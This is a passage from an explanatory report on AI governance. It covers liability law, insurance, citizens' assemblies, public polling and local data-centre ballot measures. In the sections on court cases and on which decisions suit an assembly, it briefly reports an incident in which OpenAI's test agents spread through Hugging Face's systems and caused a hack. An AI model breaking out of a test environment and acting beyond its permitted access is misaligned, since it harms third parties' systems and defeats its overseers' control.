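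Even so, the accord has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. A company that breaks a public promise can also face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and is already investigating several AI companies. Its chairman is a vice chair of Clayton's force.

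### What a court decides

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It could correct the incentive to release a model early, because the developer would have to pay for other people's losses. Courts usually decide after an injury whether a product's design was defective. In many American states, they ask whether the maker could have reduced the risk by using a reasonable alternative design, which is close to asking whether the fault was avoidable.

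It is less clear whether an AI system counts as a product. Courts have often treated software as a service or as speech, and the rules for defective products may not apply to either. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims over the design of Character.AI's app to go ahead.

Courts can also order a company to change its behaviour before it causes further harm. California is seeking such an order in a lawsuit that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company announced its evaluators. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that Bonta counts 80 known incidents.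 OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

California is suing OpenAI under state laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Attorney General Rob Bonta also argues that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive. If he wins, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, and perhaps to make fewer. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users.

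### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm.

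Suppose the ambulance company could pay $2 million a year for staff to compare its software's rankings with what later happens to patients. This would cut the yearly chance of a fault that does $50 million of harm from 10% to 2%. The staff would prevent an expected $4 million of harm a year at a cost of $2 million, so a court should find the company negligent if it does not hire them.

| Expected cost per year | Without the checks | With the checks |
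| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | $0 | $2 million |
| Harm to patients | $5 million | $1 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $5 million | $3 million |
| Company's cost with no liability | $0 | $2 million |
| Company's cost under negligence | $5 million | $2 million |
| Company's cost under strict liability | $5 million | $3 million |

Without liability, the company saves money by skipping the checks. Under either liability rule, doing the checks is cheaper. Under negligence, patients bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm because the company was careful. Strict liability makes the company pay for that harm, so it may stop selling software whose benefits are smaller than the harm that remains.

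Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court can't easily see. A judge can find out whether the company employed people to check the outcomes, but probably not whether its engineers thought hard enough about the target. But strict liability could also discourage useful products, because a developer pays for the harm its products do and isn't paid for all their benefits. For example, good ambulance software may save lives for which nobody pays the company.

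The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. For a faulty design, plaintiffs would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, but developers would also be strictly liable for products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer could be liable if it substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use contracts to escape these duties.

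The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A person who sues over a defective AI system will not have to prove that the developer was careless. If the technology makes it too difficult to prove that the system was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not discrimination or wages lost when a job applicant is unfairly rejected.

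### Harm that is hard to prove

Liability changes a company's behaviour only if victims can win. Suppose only one in five of the ambulance software's victims can prove that a wrong ranking caused their injury. The company's expected payments without the checks fall from $5 million to $1 million, so it would save money by skipping checks that cost $2 million. A court could correct this by multiplying each award by five, but it would have to know how many victims never sued.

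Proof is especially hard when a fault slightly raises a risk that people already face, as in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide. The developer also holds most of the evidence, including its tests and internal discussions. Incident reports and embedded evaluators' findings could help if victims can obtain them.

### Harm that is too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns, and economists call it judgment-proof when the damages it might owe exceed that amount. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $500 billion of harm. The precaution would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But the company would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damages, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it saves money by taking the risk.

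Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that had to pay for the whole disaster would charge the developer about $5 billion a year, or much less if the developer took the precaution. Insurers also have a reason to inspect their customers, so they could do some of the work of a regulator.

But insurers rely on losses being numerous, small and independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim over their AI systems. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million in a typical year. If all the businesses use the same model and a common fault causes the claims, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year out of a hundred. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission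 to exclude AI from some of their policies.

Nuclear power offers a partial model for AI liability. Under a 1957 law, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and all must contribute if the damage from an accident at any one plant exceeds that plant's coverage. Together, these provide about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any harm beyond that, so the public still carries the risk of the worst accidents.

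Money also can't repair some injuries. Courts award damages for a death, but the person who died can't receive them. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case, so the threat of damages could not deter a developer from taking that risk.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks in advance. When a system causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose a break-in does $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The developer would pay an extra $100 million. The prospect of such damages would give developers a reason to prevent small accidents that could become catastrophes.

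The difficulty is estimating the probability. If another expert put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100, the extra damages would be $10 billion, and a jury would have to choose between the two estimates with no record of past disasters to check them against.

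## Giving the public a direct say

The jurors who would have to choose between those two estimates are ordinary people picked by lot, as are the members of a citizens' assembly on public policy. According to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the members of an assembly reflect the make-up of the population, examine an issue and recommend what to do. The institute describes a proposal for a permanent assembly on AI in Britain. Robert Dahl, who denied that experts have any special claim to moral judgement, suggested in 1989 that about a thousand citizens chosen by lot should spend a year on a single issue.

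### How an assembly works

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how long patients in remote places may wait for an ambulance if serving the towns first saves more lives. An assembly on this question might work as follows:

1. The ministry sets the question and announces what it will do with the answer.
2. Organisers write to 20,000 random addresses. If 1,000 people accept, a computer draws 100 of them by lot so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education.
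3. Advisers who disagree with one another check the briefing for balance. The members then question engineers, doctors and relatives of patients who waited too long.
4. Over several weekends, the members discuss the question in small groups, with facilitators who keep a few people from doing all the talking.
5. The members write recommendations and vote on them.
6. The ministry accepts each recommendation or explains publicly why it doesn't.

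In this example, 95% of the households don't accept the invitation. The people who accept probably have more free time and more interest in politics, and matching their ages and regions to the population's doesn't correct for that. Organisers can also match people's opinions. For Britain's 2020 climate assembly, they chose members partly so that the group's concern about climate change matched the country's.

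Small assemblies can easily miss the people most at risk. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a pure lottery for 100 seats has a 13% chance of choosing no one from that group. With 24 seats, the chance is 62%. Organisers who want to hear from casual workers about benefit software should therefore reserve seats for them or call them as witnesses.

The last step is usually a promise with no legal force. Under the OECD's principles for such assemblies, which DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* follows, the authority should publicly commit to responding to recommendations or acting on them. Belgium's small German-speaking community goes further by requiring its parliament to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Its permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for assemblies since 2019.

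### Which decisions suit an assembly

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical fault. The table applies this distinction to some decisions about AI.

| Decision | Does it suit an assembly? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much risk to accept | Yes | Members need the experts' estimates but must weigh the harms themselves |
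| Which uses to ban | Yes | The question is largely moral and can usually wait a few months |
| How to test a model | No | Designing a test takes specialist skill, though members can name harms to test for |
| How to respond to an incident | No | OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours |
| Whether officials acted properly in an incident | Yes | Members can compare what officials did with rules agreed beforehand |

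Xiyue suggests that an assembly could set limits on emergency action in advance. For example, it could decide how long officials may keep a model shut down without a hearing. To review a shutdown later, assembly members would need to see the records, some of which might be secret.

An assembly's answer is most useful when engineers can check whether a system meets it. In the example of the benefit office's fraud detector, the stricter setting flagged about 15 honest people for each extra fraud it caught. If an assembly set the limit at five, the office would have to use the other setting or improve the software. If an assembly instead limited a frontier model's chance of causing a disaster to one in a million, no one could currently show that a model meets that limit. A ban on a particular use, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, would be easier to enforce.

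### Exercises on AI so far

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly by having a model revise its own answers to fit a list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. The participants voted online on short statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

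The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. They then trained one experimental model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test.

The participants heard no witnesses and held no discussions, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to an assembly. Its method also favoured principles that hardly anyone disputes. The organisers left out statements that put the common good above individual liberty, and statements that did the reverse, because both kinds divided the participants. A chatbot's designers still have to decide what it should do when the two conflict. Anthropic was free to ignore the result. In 2024, it adopted one principle from the exercise, on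 respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

IPPOSI, a platform for patients' organisations, scientists and industry, held a national citizens' jury in Ireland on AI in health care from September to December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the 24 jurors, chosen to represent the population, made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation and a rule that AI should always work alongside humans. IPPOSI could publish the recommendations but couldn't make the government adopt them. An Irish parliamentary committee has since recommended a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*.

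The most recent large exercise was in California. Between May and July 2026, the state invited every resident to answer questions about how AI affected their work and what the government should do. Small groups then discussed the answers online. More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The three ideas with the most support were making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely (Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)).

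The state chose the discussion groups by lottery, but only from people who had already taken part and expressed interest, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. A lottery among volunteers can't remove the bias in who volunteers. If 40% of residents want a certain rule and are twice as likely as the others to sign up, about 57% of participants will want it, whether there are 2,700 of them or 270,000. An advantage of open invitations is that people who know the subject or have suffered from it are more likely to come forward.

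Governor Newsom's order of 21 May tells state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable" (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei (2026), in *California wants to hear from you*). An agency can therefore disregard a finding it considers impracticable. A California Legislature analysis of AB 2103, a bill on the programme, describes a requirement to report what became of earlier recommendations. This would at least let residents see which recommendations the state had ignored.

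None of these exercises was binding, and neither was a Swiss one in which 40 randomly selected people made 20 proposals on AI (EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). Even a president's promise may not ensure that citizens' proposals are adopted. Emmanuel Macron told 150 French citizens chosen by lot that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament then weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

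A good reason not to make an assembly's recommendations binding is that voters can remove a legislator but not an assembly member. If elected politicians had to reply with reasons by a fixed date, they would still make the decision but would find it harder to ignore the recommendations.

### Whether the members know enough

People picked at random can learn a good deal about an issue in a short time, though they will usually start out knowing less about AI than legislators do. In 1994, about 300 randomly chosen Britons spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. The share who knew that Britain imprisoned more people than other western European countries rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%.

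Opinions can also change on subjects that divide the parties. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy. The share of Republicans among them who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Similar voters who stayed at home changed their minds much less.

These results don't show that a weekend would be enough to learn about AI. The size of a prison population is a simple fact, but experts disagree about how dangerous advanced models are, so no quiz could measure whether members had learned the right answer. Still, assembly members can spend several weekends on a single question, while most legislators must vote on hundreds of subjects. Members also don't need to raise money or win an election.

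A change of opinion is also weak evidence of better judgement, because the members may have just adopted the views of whoever wrote the briefing.

### Whether the organisers steer the result

Organisers can influence an assembly before it meets by choosing its question. In spring 2026, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked an assembly how digital progress and AI could support a self-determined life in old age. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026), the members proposed a chatbot to answer questions about long-term care. That may be a good idea, but the question assumed that AI would help. If the state had asked which parts of care should never involve AI, the members might have proposed bans.

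Supporters of assemblies recognise the problem. Andrew Butler, a constitutional lawyer, said at a forum in New Zealand's parliament that all the studies emphasise the importance of how organisers frame the issue (Radio New Zealand's *Citizens assemblies* (2026)). Organisers would have less influence if members could change the question and call their own witnesses.

Researchers can measure the effect of a briefing. In 2023, Stanford University brought more than 700 Californians together online to discuss the state's future. It also surveyed two control groups, one of which received the video briefing while the other did not, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*. Suppose a similar study on AI found these levels of support for licensing frontier models:

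| Group | Support for licensing |
| --- | --- |
| No briefing and no discussion | 40% |
| Briefing only | 55% |
| Briefing and discussion | 60% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, the briefing changed support by 15 percentage points and the discussion by another five. A legislator should then look closely at who wrote the briefing. A government could also run two assemblies, each briefed by a different side of the debate. If both assemblies recommended licences, neither briefing is likely to be the reason.

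### Whom people trust to set the rules

Most polls ask people what they think before they have heard any evidence. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which nine out of ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted mandatory independent safety standards for developers even if these slowed development. They also cite a 2025 poll by the organisation Fathom in which 56% of respondents would entrust the guardrails to independent experts.

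Fathom campaigns for IVOs, the private auditors that several states now recognise. In its poll, 67% of respondents had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% called them an important first step. Few respondents can have heard of IVOs before, so their answers probably depended heavily on how Fathom described them.

The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI policy, reported similar distrust of government and companies in April 2025. It found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew did not offer independent experts as a third choice, so its results don't confirm Fathom's 56%.

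Trust in government also depends on who is in power. In a survey described in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026), Democrats and independents trusted the federal government with AI significantly less than other respondents did. Rose suggests that Republican control of Washington is the likely reason. The answers might be quite different after the next presidential election.

People who trust experts may still not want them to decide alone. Californians polled by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wanted government, industry, universities and civil society to develop guardrails together. The phrase "independent experts" is also appealing but doesn't specify who would choose and pay the experts.

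### The votes on data centres

A local ballot measure can have legal force, unlike an assembly's recommendations. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models, and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts include a few more measures but show the same pattern. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

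Ohio had the most measures. All 18 communities that voted there chose limits, and Piqua's voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* quotes Angela Huffman, a leading opponent of one project, who said she was not against AI in general but thought the industry had neglected local people's interests.

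The exception was Harwood, a town of about 800 people in North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure meant to slow industrial projects. Michael Swartz, who had organised the petition for it, complained that with the town's wording on the ballot, "even I would've voted no" (Thornton and Ford, in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*). Officials can evidently influence a referendum through its wording, as organisers can influence an assembly through the question they give it.

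These votes are weak evidence of voters' views on AI safety. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. Someone could have all those worries without objecting to the AI models, and someone who fears advanced AI might still welcome a data centre for the tax revenue. Pollsters asked about AI and data centres together in the November exit poll, so its results don't separate the two groups either.

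A town also can't make a model safer by refusing to host the computers, because the developer can train the same model elsewhere. Many of the new limits apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. It also reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts of capacity should open by 2027.

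If many more places refused, a shortage of computing power could slow the development of frontier models and give researchers more time to study them. But each developer would still choose its own tests and decide when to release its models.
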